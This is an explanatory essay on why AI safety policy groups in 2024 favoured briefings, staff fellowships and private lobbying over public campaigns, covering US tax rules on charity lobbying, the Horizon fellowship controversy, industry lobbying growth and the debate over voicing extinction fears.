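# Why AI safety policy groups avoided public campaigns in 2024

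## Which groups stayed quiet, and what that meant

AI safety policy groups are nonprofits that try to persuade governments to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. They worry about people using AI to make biological weapons, about AI systems escaping human control and, in the worst case, about advanced AI causing human extinction. Many work in Washington, and several have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charitable money and careers to where they will do the most good.

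In 2023 these groups had the public's attention. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had both won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader of Meta signed. The release also cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future. The statement did not mention a bill or suggest any action for readers to take. Its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), said that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that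 the statement should "open up discussion".

In 2024 most of the groups briefed congressional staff, placed experts in government offices and published research. Few asked citizens to write, march or vote. People in and around the groups have given three reasons: a campaign might split the issue along party lines, the groups might lose credibility by talking about extinction, and expertise might bring more influence than public attention. Critics answered that without organised supporters, the groups could not defend what they won. The groups seldom published their reasoning. The Semafor reporter Louise Matsakis sought comment from two of them for *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (2023), and neither replied. Much of the evidence about motives therefore comes from former insiders and critics.

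### Ways of influencing policy

Insider work, which its practitioners call the "inside game", means influencing policy through briefings, staff placements, research and private advice. Varun Krovi, who headed government relations for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the centre's lobbying arm, described it in ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*. He offered to answer technical questions from members of Congress and their staff, and found this "incredibly powerful" because he was not asking anyone to support or oppose a bill.

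In direct advocacy, or lobbying, a group also asks officials to support a particular policy, which it can do without voters hearing about it. Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the Center for AI Policy, a small Washington group founded in 2023, wrote in a 2025 fundraising post that the group had held 406 congressional meetings. His staff met with most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate for half an hour about once a quarter, and urged them to back mandatory safety audits for the most advanced AI systems.

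A public campaign is an organised effort to get citizens to press officials or companies, through protests, advertising, petitions or calls to lawmakers. On 13 May 2024, supporters of PauseAI, a protest group that wants governments to halt development of the most advanced models, demonstrated in thirteen countries. About 20 of them chanted outside a government department in London, according to TIME's *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (2024).

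Campaigners usually want to raise an issue's salience, which is how much it matters to people compared with other issues. Salience is separate from which side people take. Insulate Britain blocked major roads to demand better home insulation, and the public disliked the tactic. But according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, credited the blockades with making insulation a far more prominent issue, and more moderate groups then won policy changes. The 61 percent in the 2023 poll measures opinion, and people who tell a pollster that AI threatens humanity may still vote based on other issues, such as food prices.

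A constituency is made up of organised supporters whom politicians expect to reward or punish them over an issue. Green-Lowe thought Congress would probably ignore a group that could not say whom it represented, since members want laws that are popular as well as sound. His organisation made a small start on building a constituency in February 2025, when it brought 14 university teams to Capitol Hill to demonstrate AI risks to staffers. He reasoned that a coalition of twenty student groups is harder to dismiss than a single group, which can look naive.

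### The organisations in 2024

Research institutes made up a large part of the field. The Centre for the Governance of AI, in Britain, produced mostly academic work on policy. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy began publishing in September 2023. Matsakis traced its money through an effective altruist think tank to Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy had by then spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI. It also gave to the Center for a New American Security, an established defence think tank.

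The Horizon Institute for Public Service ran fellowships that trained specialists in AI and biotechnology and helped them find one- or two-year posts in Senate offices, congressional committees, federal departments and think tanks. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* names Open Philanthropy as Horizon's first funder. According to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, every fellow who had finished the programme stayed in policy or public service. This does not show how much the fellows changed any decision. The Centre for the Governance of AI also ran fellowships alongside its research.

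The lobbying groups were newer. They included the Center for AI Policy, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which the entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend initially funded himself. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, launched in August 2023, commissioned polls that news outlets reported on. By October it had met with two dozen lawmakers and was planning to start formal lobbying.

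The protest groups were PauseAI and Stop AI, which opposes the building of superintelligence. PauseAI forbids its members from breaking the law. Both groups addressed the public first, unlike nearly everyone else in the field.

### What US tax law allowed

Some groups stayed quiet for legal reasons. Research institutes and fellowship programmes in the United States are usually charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. Their donors can deduct gifts from taxable income, and in exchange the charities may do only a little lobbying. By default, lobbying must remain an "insubstantial part" of a charity's activities, but the law doesn't define lobbying for this test. A charity can instead make the 501(h) election, which provides fixed spending limits and exact definitions.

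Alliance for Justice's *What is Lobbying Under the 501(h) Election?* (2021) defines direct lobbying as a communication with a legislator or a legislator's staff that expresses a view about specific legislation. It defines grassroots lobbying as a communication with the public that expresses such a view and includes a call to action. A call to action can be an instruction to contact a legislator, a legislator's phone number or address, a petition or ready-made email, or the name of a legislator who opposes the measure or is undecided. If any element is missing, the communication is not lobbying.

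The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives the full sliding scale for these limits. A charity may spend on lobbying up to 20 percent of the first $500,000 it spends each year on its charitable purposes, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the next $500,000, and 5 percent of everything above $1.5 million, up to a ceiling of $1 million. Under the Internal Revenue Code, no more than a quarter of that allowance may go to grassroots lobbying.

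| Charity's annual spending | Most it may spend on all lobbying | Most it may spend on grassroots lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $100,000 | $25,000 |
| $2 million | $250,000 | $62,500 |
| $5 million | $400,000 | $100,000 |
| $17 million or more | $1 million | $250,000 |

A charity with a $17 million budget can spend about 6 percent of it on lobbying, and about 1.5 percent on asking the public to contact legislators about a bill. If it exceeds either limit, it pays a 25 percent tax on the excess, and if it lobbies too much over a four-year period, it may lose its tax exemption.

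These rules restrict public campaigns more than insider work. Nonpartisan research does not count as lobbying, even when it ends in a recommendation, if it gives a full and fair account of the facts and the charity makes it generally available. Technical advice that a congressional committee requests in writing does not count either. Regulations and executive orders do not count as legislation, so a charity could have argued for any clause of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI without using any of its lobbying allowance. When a charity urges its own members to write to Congress, the law treats the message as direct lobbying, which has the larger limit, but this does not help a think tank without members.

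Funders that are private foundations also face restrictions. They must pay a special tax on money they spend trying to influence legislation, according to the IRS's *Private foundation taxable expenditures*. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), a foundation may still give general support to a charity that does some lobbying, provided that it does not earmark the money for lobbying.

Tax law does not explain all of the silence, however. A charity may discuss a broad social problem in public as much as it likes, even one that a bill addresses, as long as it does not argue the merits of the bill or urge people to act on it. So a charity could have bought television advertisements about extinction risk throughout 2024. The IRS's *Taxable expenditures* states a similar exception for private foundations.

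Founders who wanted to lobby could also form a "social welfare" organisation under section 501(c)(4). The IRS says such a group may make lobbying its primary activity, and the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* describes the amount it may do as unlimited, but donors cannot deduct their gifts. The Center for AI Policy, which took this form, reported $77,591 of lobbying in the first quarter of 2025, according to Legis1, a site that tracks lobbying disclosures. A charity lobbying at that pace, roughly $310,000 a year, would have needed an annual budget of about $3.2 million to stay within its limit. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund had the same freedom to lobby, but its head of government relations still praised the advantages of not asking for votes, so his restraint was a choice and not a legal requirement.

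### The political setting and the press

A federal AI law had poor prospects in 2024. Republicans held the House and Democrats the Senate, so every bill needed support from both parties, and a presidential election was due in November. ABC News reported that neither chamber was likely to pass AI legislation before then. Green-Lowe later called that Congress "historically slow and unproductive". His group had persuaded three congressional offices to accept its edits to their AI bills, but none of the bills passed.

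Industry lobbying had meanwhile grown sharply. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, counted 460 organisations lobbying on AI in 2023, almost three times as many as the year before, and 462 in 2024. Most of their lobbyists wanted to convince policymakers in Washington that fears about AI were overblown. Like Krovi, they worked largely by teaching, using slides and briefing papers, so the safety groups were competing with better-funded lobbyists who used the same methods. Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared the academics' position to trying to explain something to a person in the front row of a heavy metal concert.

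The press had also become less receptive to warnings about AI. In the week of the PauseAI protests, Ilya Sutskever, the last influential leader at OpenAI known to question the company's haste, left the firm. Axios' *Doomers have lost the AI fight* treated his departure as the defeat of the "doomers", a mocking name for people who expect AI to end in catastrophe. It argued that their scenarios had come to look far-fetched as the public got used to the limits of the available tools, though it allowed that they kept "some footholds in Washington". Techdirt's *2024*, a hostile review of the year, described a backlash against the "AI panic" of 2023. Both pieces are good evidence of the tone that a safety group could expect from reporters, but weaker evidence about voters. Axios offered no polling, and its main subject was who held power in Silicon Valley.

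### Exceptions

Groups tended to stay quiet, but some did not. PauseAI had been protesting since 2023. *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever* announced its October protests at seven locations in six countries. The crowds stayed small, probably not only because the policy groups were cautious. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American branch, said in 2024 that people who truly understand the issue "tend to not like protesting". The Center for AI Policy openly argued for binding rules and courted journalists, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund co-sponsored SB 1047, a California safety bill that became a very public fight.

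Social Change Lab concluded in 2025 that most advocacy across the field had been "insider-focused". Its researchers believe social movements may suit the problem well, so they have a stake in this conclusion. But their description fits the list of organisations, which included only a few, recently founded protest groups.

A group could avoid addressing the public and still be frank with officials about its fears. In repeated meetings on Capitol Hill, the Center for AI Policy's staff spoke plainly about catastrophic risk, a term that also covers disasters short of extinction. Green-Lowe found it "humbling and startling" how many staffers had never heard the idea. A public campaign could also focus on jobs and not mention extinction. One demonstrator at the London protest in May 2024, a freelance writer, raised both concerns. She told TIME that demand for her work had fallen since ChatGPT appeared,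 but that she had come mainly because she feared what later systems might do.

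## The case for expertise inside government, 2022 to early 2024

The case for insider work started from how little officials knew about AI. Fewer than 1 percent of people who earn doctorates in AI go into government, according to Founders Pledge, and politicians in both parties admitted they were struggling. Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, said the government was "constantly playing catch-up" with technology. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, said Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" with AI. Remco Zwetsloot, who co-founded the Horizon Institute, told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that the country could not leave governing such technologies entirely to companies, but that government struggled to play its part because it lacked independent expertise.

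Officials who knew little about AI had mostly not taken sides on it. In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* (2025), Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, compared this period to writing on a blank sheet of paper. In 2023, politicians knew they didn't understand AI and wanted someone to explain it. Safety advocates could do that, and they included their warnings in the explanation. Leicht's main example is Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, who met prominent safety advocates several times. Leicht credits those meetings with the founding of Britain's AI Safety Institute and the international summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

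The journalist Ezra Klein, who had watched Washington for 20 years, explained how experts might influence the details of a law. He was speaking to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism, in the interview *Ezra Klein on existential risk from AI* (2023). He said many think tank reports have almost no readers, but if a report has seven, five may be congressional staffers who have to work on the issue. As he understood it, *Jump-Starting America*, a book few people have read, had been important to the CHIPS bill, which subsidises American chip factories.

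Klein also expected Congress to do little about AI until a system caused some ordinary kind of disaster, such as a death, a failure of critical infrastructure or an enormous online scam. Congress would then legislate, using whatever proposals were already around. "You need ideas on the shelf, not in your drawer," he told the safety community. He thought officials would take ideas from sources they trusted, and that it would help if they already knew the people involved. He therefore advised experts to move to Washington and spend years getting to know officials and their staff.

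He thought less of the message a public campaign would probably have carried. Asking for a pause because AI might kill everybody was not, in his view, "a winning position". He preferred to make companies meet a standard before releasing a product, which would slow them down for a reason voters accept in other industries. He was an experienced observer, but he offered no polling to support this judgment. His theory also has a gap, because when a disaster made AI a prominent issue, companies would have their own reports ready and their own allies in Congress.

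### Free labour for sympathetic legislators

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) explains how insider work can influence a legislator without changing her mind. It starts with the puzzle of why lobbyists spend most of their time on legislators who already agree with them. If lobbyists were buying votes or trying to persuade, they would go to the undecided. Congressional offices also give extensive access to think tanks and public interest groups that have no campaign money to offer and few members to mobilise.

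Hall and Deardorff proposed that lobbying is mostly free labour for legislators. A legislator has limited effort, including her staff's time, to divide between one issue and everything else she cares about. In their model, a budget line shows every combination of progress on the two that she can achieve, and she picks the one she likes best. The lobbyist moves this line outward, without changing her preferences, by supplying research, draft amendments, speeches or news of how other members plan to vote.

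Suppose a senator's office has 100 hours of staff time a month and always devotes a tenth of its available time to AI. If a lobbyist saves the office 10 hours by doing AI research for it, the office has the equivalent of 110 hours, and AI gets 11 of them, one more than before. The staff spend the other nine hours they saved on issues such as farm bills and veterans' benefits. In an office that devotes half its time to AI, the same help would add five hours of work on the issue, which is why lobbyists prefer to help their strongest allies.

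Lobbyists can do better if their help depends on the office's own effort, as with a matching grant. If the lobbyist works one hour for each hour the office spends on AI, and the office still spends 10, AI gets 20 hours of work. The lobbyist has again given 10 hours, but all of them went to AI. Hall and Deardorff think most lobbying resembles this, since an office has to assign staff to an amendment before it can use a lobbyist's help with it.

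Hall and Deardorff's theory predicts that sympathetic legislators will welcome groups that have no voters behind them, and will work harder with their help. They cite research suggesting that public interest groups have an advantage in offering this help, because they have a reputation for accuracy and the press treats their reports more favourably than those of companies.

But free labour helps allies, and AI safety had few in 2023. In the model, lobbying to change a legislator's mind makes sense only when the legislator's preference is weak, a public vote is likely and the result is in doubt. AI bills in Congress rarely got near a vote. The theory therefore gives more support to placing an expert with an interested senator than to briefing every office on Capitol Hill.

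Hall and Deardorff did not treat quiet help as a substitute for a public campaign. In one of their examples, the American Lung Association persuades parents of asthmatic children that air pollution matters. Legislators who favour clean air then work harder on it. Opponents may keep their views but become less active to avoid being blamed by the parents, and a legislator near the middle may switch sides. A campaign like this would make research and draft amendments more useful to the legislators who receive them.

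### The Horizon fellowship

Horizon's fellowship placed staff in government offices. It was the clearest attempt to put expertise inside government, though Horizon doesn't lobby and says it has no policy goals.

Zwetsloot got the idea for the Horizon fellowship in 2019, while recruiting for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. He met engineers who understood AI but were risky hires because they had no policy experience. It was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. He had no nonprofit of his own, so Open Philanthropy, which was also CSET's main funder, incubated the fellowship and provided almost $3 million for the 2022 class. Horizon then became independent and spent $2.66 million in its first year.

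Fellows train part-time for about ten weeks, mostly online, and learn who does what in Washington and how to write for policymakers. They then talk to possible hosts, and if both sides agree, Horizon pays for the placement. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 a year, and recent graduates earned $70,000. Zwetsloot kept pay well below industry levels because he wanted people who would later stay on for a government salary.

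Zwetsloot said Open Philanthropy was always meant to be one funder among several. Horizon received $30.1 million in grants from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024, according to Grantable, a site that compiles tax filings. The largest grant, $11.8 million, made up almost two-fifths of that total and came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, Open Philanthropy's main backers.

In October 2023 more than a dozen Horizon fellows were working in Washington. Three worked for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the senators closest to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation. Another worked for Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for AI companies. Current and former fellows also worked at the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee, the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and think tanks such as RAND. Founders Pledge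 later put the number of placements at more than 50, and by 2025 Horizon described a community of over 85 colleagues and alumni.

Fellows working in Congress and federal agencies were in an excellent position to influence the details of a bill. A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay their salaries. Open Philanthropy wrote on a web page that fellows would draft legislation and educate members of Congress. At least two fellows attended the Senate's AI Insight Forum in September 2023, a closed meeting of senators, researchers and technology executives.

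But the host offices decided what fellows worked on, and often chose something else. The fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act. Young's fellow, a biosecurity specialist, spent most of the time on a biotechnology commission. As an example of the programme's success, Zwetsloot cited a fellow who had helped the health department run its free Covid test and mask programme. Hall and Deardorff's model predicts that an office given extra staff will use them on its own priorities. For a donor who cared only about catastrophic AI risk, the fellowship was an inefficient way to buy influence. It may still have served Zwetsloot's stated aim of having enough people in government who could answer questions about new technology.

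### Politico's investigation

On 13 October 2023, Brendan Bordelon described the fellowship to a much larger audience in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, calling Horizon one part of a "sprawling web" of influence. Open Philanthropy had also given CSET $97 million in two grants, and in 2023 it gave RAND more than $15 million to study AI and biosecurity.

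Tim Stretton, who works on congressional oversight at the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, made the most direct charge. He said that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests, or draft laws that might benefit their backers. He thought Horizon's fellows were doing this, and called it "a conflict of interest." Politico listed Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, one of Open Philanthropy's senior staff sat on Anthropic's board, and Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president. Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

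Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, said that if the government required a licence to build advanced AI, only a few rich companies could meet the conditions, and the rule would protect them from competitors. She and other critics also thought that talk of distant catastrophe distracted Congress from bias, misinformation and privacy.

Zwetsloot replied that the programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". He said Horizon didn't select applicants for their belief in long-term AI risks or direct them to particular offices. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said the funder had played no active role in choosing, training or placing fellows. He called the suggestion of a financial motive "misguided" and argued that rules for the most advanced models would cost the big companies most. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from Anthropic to philanthropy. Zwetsloot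 and Levine pointed out that other organisations, including TechCongress, paid for congressional fellows in the same way.

The replies are fairly convincing about money. Bordelon did not name a clause that a fellow had written to help OpenAI or Anthropic, and the offices that answered him said that senators or permanent staff made the decisions. The replies are less convincing about policy, because Bordelon found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 saying the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". The same document promised ideological diversity and said applicants need not hold any particular worldview, so it showed what the funder hoped for without setting an ideological test. Stretton's rule would apply to Open Philanthropy even if it had no financial interest, because it plainly had views about AI policy.

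### Why exposure made a low profile look both prudent and suspicious

The article gave people doing insider work a good reason to avoid attention. Horizon needed offices in both parties to trust its fellows, and those offices now had to explain to a reporter what the fellows did. Days later, Lazzaro (2023) repeated the story in a *Fortune* newsletter and wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later brought similar complaints to conservative readers. Staffers who had read either piece might well have been warier of later fellows.

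But critics also objected to the low profile. "It's all kind of hidden," Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told Politico. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the House's ethics office, thought the use of Horizon looked like an attempt to mask the programme's ties, and called for full disclosure. Horizon had, however, published its fellows' names and placements, and Bordelon took many of his facts from its website. He had stronger evidence of secrecy from Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher. In April 2023 Alstott had circulated a proposal for licensing AI, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staffers, and asked recipients to keep it "off the public internet". Such requests are normal in Washington but look bad when a newspaper reports them. RAND said the draft was not final.

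Some people inside the field shared the critics' unease. *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made?*, a 2024 report, draws on interviews with 17 specialists. Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, said AI safety was "too structurally power-seeking". He listed its efforts to raise large sums, gain influence in companies and governments, give preference in jobs and grants to people worried about AI risk, keep information secret and recruit high school students. Techdirt later quoted this list as evidence against the movement. Holly Elmore of PauseAI, also interviewed, objected to the hope of solving the problem through back-room deals among elites.

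Ngo explained the problem more fully in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*. He argued that outsiders can't check a group's motives, so they look at whether its actions would make it more powerful. They resist if so, even when the group has good arguments. He thought this explained some of the hostility to billionaire funding and the "conspiratorial" tone of some reporting. He did not accuse anyone of selfishness, and he accepted that nobody gets much done without gaining some power.

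Ngo also warned that people overrate the harm of bad publicity, and that trying to avoid it often does more harm. On this view, a group that says less after a hostile article makes the next one easier to write. He recommended work that informs the public or prevents any group from gaining too much power over AI, since outsiders are less likely to see such work as a power grab.

### Business and quiet politics

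Insider work also put safety groups in competition with businesses, which were better at it. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan made rules on hostile takeovers for his book *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011). Company managers got the rules they wanted in all four countries, according to Understanding Society's *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of the book. Morgan and Ibsen (2021), in *Quiet Politics and the power of business*, quote his conclusion that "business power goes down as political salience goes up."

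When voters don't care about an issue, politicians gain little by learning its details, so they rely on people who already know them. Companies have those people and can afford to send lobbyists to every meeting. Culpepper thought these advantages, not campaign donations, were the real source of managers' influence. Managers also sat on the committees that wrote the rules. In 1997 a Dutch committee under a former chief executive, with no union members, produced 40 recommendations for a voluntary code of corporate governance. Companies essentially ignored the recommendations and kept their takeover defences, which was what managers wanted most.

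When voters do start to care, companies can lose badly. Managers' pay became a public issue in Switzerland after the airline Swissair collapsed in 2001 and people learned how much its executives had earned. Business opposed a popular initiative to restrain pay, but 67.9 percent of voters approved it in 2013.

If Culpepper is right, the safety groups had chosen the kind of politics where companies do best. Like the companies, they relied on expertise and private access, but they had much less money. Hall and Deardorff had conceded a similar point about their own theory. In that theory, public interest groups can influence legislators by giving them free labour, but that doesn't mean they can offset business, because richer groups can give more of it.

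There are two reasons to be cautious about applying Culpepper's finding to AI. Managers have most of the expertise on takeover rules, while many leading AI experts worked in universities. Companies can also win public fights. German banks won looser European rules on how much capital they must hold by persuading other businesses and unions that the rules would reduce lending to smaller firms.

Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, added that groups other than business can use quiet politics, and pointed to Danish trade unions. But the unions had a constituency, and when their leaders made private deals with employers that members disliked, the members rejected the deals. Culpepper also found that populist politicians were undermining the deference to experts that business had relied on. The safety groups' best asset was also deference to their expertise, and they could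 have lost it in a public fight.

### The growth of industry lobbying

By May 2024, Culpepper's theory could be compared with lobbying figures. Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* counted 1,552 lobbyists hired to work on AI in 2022 and 3,410 in 2023, an increase of 120 percent. These totals count a lobbyist once for each client, and the number of individual people in 2023 was 2,136. Horizon had a little over a dozen fellows in Washington that autumn. A fellow working full-time in a Senate office has far better access than a visiting lobbyist, but the industry could reach many more offices.

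Many of the lobbyists probably had no opinion about catastrophic risk. They worked for banks, hospitals and phone companies as well as technology firms. *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?* (Henshall, 2024) reported that Amazon, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft each spent over $10 million on lobbying, but nobody outside the companies knew how much of this concerned AI. Many companies said in public that they would cooperate with regulation but took a different position in closed meetings, which is easier to do when voters aren't following the issue.

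*AI Lobby Expands* reported that the number of organisations lobbying on AI grew by more than 20 percent in the first half of 2024, but the OpenSecrets figures cited earlier show almost no change over the full year. Spending kept rising after 2024. Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic spent more on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 than ever before.

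Lawmakers' statements gave some indication of who was persuading whom, which can't be determined from lobbying totals. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman who co-chaired the House task force on AI, had once called himself "freaked out" by the most advanced systems and asked for regulation. By May 2024 he was saying he would need to know what harm a law was meant to stop before passing it. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the task force, had spent months talking to IBM and its allies, a loose group including Meta, the chipmaker Nvidia and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In April he called licensing "the wrong path" and said more of his colleagues now doubted that advanced AI was so dangerous.

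These changes weaken the claim that officials without fixed views were an opportunity for safety experts. If one good briefing could win over a congressman in 2023, IBM could change his mind with a series of them in 2024, and he had no organised voters to answer to either way. Lieu may simply have learned more and become less worried. But the industry could keep supplying information longer than the safety groups could. Sludge (2026) reported that academics thought presenting lobbying as education also gave the industry an edge over impartial policy groups.

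Lawmakers and lobbyists told ABC News that the industry's campaign had worked, citing the lack of any federal AI law. The lack of a law is weaker evidence, since Congress was passing very little on any subject. The industry was also divided. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged Congress to license advanced AI, while Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". Even so, 2024 went much as Culpepper would have predicted.

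### Later judgments

By 2025 Leicht thought that the approach of 2023 had stopped working in the countries that matter most for AI. Politicians had learned something about the technology and overestimated how much they knew, so they no longer wanted neutral experts to explain it. They also no longer believed the experts were neutral, since anyone could look up which side an expert had taken on the California bill SB 1047. Advocates therefore had to build alliances and give politicians a reason to put their issue first, as other lobbyists do.

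Leicht also doubted that safety rules could pass unnoticed through "Secret Congress", the bipartisan lawmaking that happens when the public isn't paying attention. Bills pass that way if they cost little money and cause little political trouble. Strict rules for a valuable industry are expensive and contentious, so one party will have a reason to draw public attention to them. He traced part of the problem to effective altruism's early decision to be an elite movement with little to say to the general public. He didn't think the groups could easily reverse that decision, because they had hired people and developed arguments to suit it.

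His essay relies on his own observation of politics, not a survey of officials, though Lieu's change of mind fits his argument well. Demand for technical staff seems to have lasted longer than demand for advocates' briefings. An office that distrusts an expert with a proposal may still welcome one who will do its work for a year. Horizon was still recruiting in July 2026, and Binghamton University's notice to students, *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), listed the Department of War among the fellowship's placements.

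In 2026 a co-founder of CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, argued that the field still paid too little attention to work that the public never sees. About 70 percent of CeSIA's work is private memos and letters, each to a single policymaker. At first he brought urgent talking points to meetings, a method he called the "bazooka", but he found that it could ruin a relationship in a country where three or four people make the decisions. He now preferred to find out what an official was working on and help with that, even if it had little to do with catastrophic risk. Months later, the official might ask him about something related to catastrophic risk.

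He said CeSIA had helped write the questions that AI companies answer under the Hiroshima AI Process, a reporting scheme that began with the G7 countries. It had added one question on whistleblower protection and another on the thresholds at which a model's risks become unacceptable. These are small gains, but a group demanding a halt to AI development would probably not have had the chance to ask for them.

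In defending this approach, he made several concessions to campaigners. He acknowledged that an adviser who wants to stay useful may stop saying anything unwelcome, and that an election can remove every official the adviser knows. He accepted that outside pressure might have created some of the opportunities that insiders used. He had also withdrawn an earlier draft's claim that the general public has no power, because public concern is the main reason child safety dominates AI policy in several countries. CeSIA commissioned a poll in which French respondents favoured international "red lines" for AI by nine to one, and it privately shows officials the result to assure them that they can safely support the idea.

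Another person working on AI policy in France doubted how much credit CeSIA could claim. They also said that bad advice in a private memo may never be corrected, whereas other people criticise a group's public mistakes and it can improve. Bad private advice can also turn an official against every other safety group without any of them learning why.

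## Whether talk of extinction costs credibility, 2023 to 2024

Advisers who feared human extinction from AI often said little about it because they depended on officials' goodwill. They reasoned that officials, who have no time to check most claims about AI, listen to people who seem sensible. A warning that AI might kill everyone would sound like science fiction, and the adviser who gave it would lose some of their trust. Officials would then pay less attention when the adviser recommended safety audits or a reporting rule, which Congress might actually pass.

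Policy groups rarely wrote down their worry that talk of extinction would damage their credibility. The fullest accounts come from an argument that began in October 2023, when Connor Leahy and a co-author who signed as Gabe published the essay "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy". Leahy ran Conjecture, a London AI safety company. He and Gabe had talked to many people about halting AI development, and too many had answered that a halt was infeasible, that they would push for something feasible instead, and that an extreme position would make officials take them less seriously.

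One of the longest replies to *Lying is cowardice not strategy* came from someone who had talked with policy staff while evaluating a grant. These staff often argued for regulation by warning that terrorists might use AI to design biological weapons. The commenter thought they sincerely believed this but worried more about AI taking over, and talked about bioweapons because officials would find that risk easier to take seriously.

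The commenter also explained why advisers cared what other people said. Suppose some newcomers visit congressional offices to propose a licensing scheme for AI, and get basic facts about Congress wrong. The staffers are polite, then laugh about the meeting over drinks. When an established think tank proposes a similar scheme six months later, the staffers already associate the idea with fools. The commenter called this "poisoning the well", and suspected that many advisers regarded talk of takeover as a blunder similar to the newcomers' errors. If the commenter was right, a loud public campaign about extinction could hurt groups that had nothing to do with it.

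They had some reason to expect scorn. *Big bang, low bar* recalls that in 2023, while people were discussing existential risk in the White House and 10 Downing Street, the editors of *Nature* called such narratives "fearmongering" and asked for attention to present harms. (Existential risk includes extinction and also outcomes in which humanity survives but permanently loses control of its future.)

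Actual cases of lost credibility are harder to find. The commenter had heard secondhand of one person in Washington who lost standing by admitting serious concern about AI takeover. *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* is a conversation between Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, and a former Conjecture employee who had moved to Washington. The former employee had also heard secondhand of a congressional office that took someone less seriously after a mention of existential risk. The two stories may be about the same person. Other staffers had told the former employee that the subject would be poorly received, without citing examples.

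The fear seems to have been common. A technical researcher replying to a post in *Holly Elmore's Shortform* described the policy professionals they had met as "infinitely scared" of mentioning extinction risk or a pause, and invited insiders to disagree.

### Conjecture's attack

Leahy and Gabe made a moral claim and a strategic one. The moral claim was that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, whatever the motive. They thought many people in AI safety privately believed that a saner world would already have stopped work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, and that continuing meant a more than 10 percent chance that everyone would die. These people had not said so in public.

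The essay's main example was the responsible scaling policy. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) explains that in such a policy, an AI developer states what level of AI capabilities it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would have to stop until the protections improve. METR, which tests AI models and was then called ARC Evals, expected good policies to reduce the risk of catastrophe significantly but didn't expect voluntary commitments to be enough. Leahy and Gabe objected that METR had presented the policies as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. They said companies racing to build AGI used this language against them, and that people kept telling them hardly anyone in AI safety wanted to stop.

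Advisers' strategy was to stay inside the Overton window, the range of proposals that people can make in politics at a given time without seeming absurd, which they took as given. Leahy and Gabe answered that the advisers' silence was keeping the window narrow, writing, "YOU ARE the Overton window." They imagined Open Philanthropy and METR's parent organisation announcing together that AGI development should stop. Safety staff at the AI companies would repeat the message, then some of the companies' leaders would too, and soon nobody would look strange for saying it.

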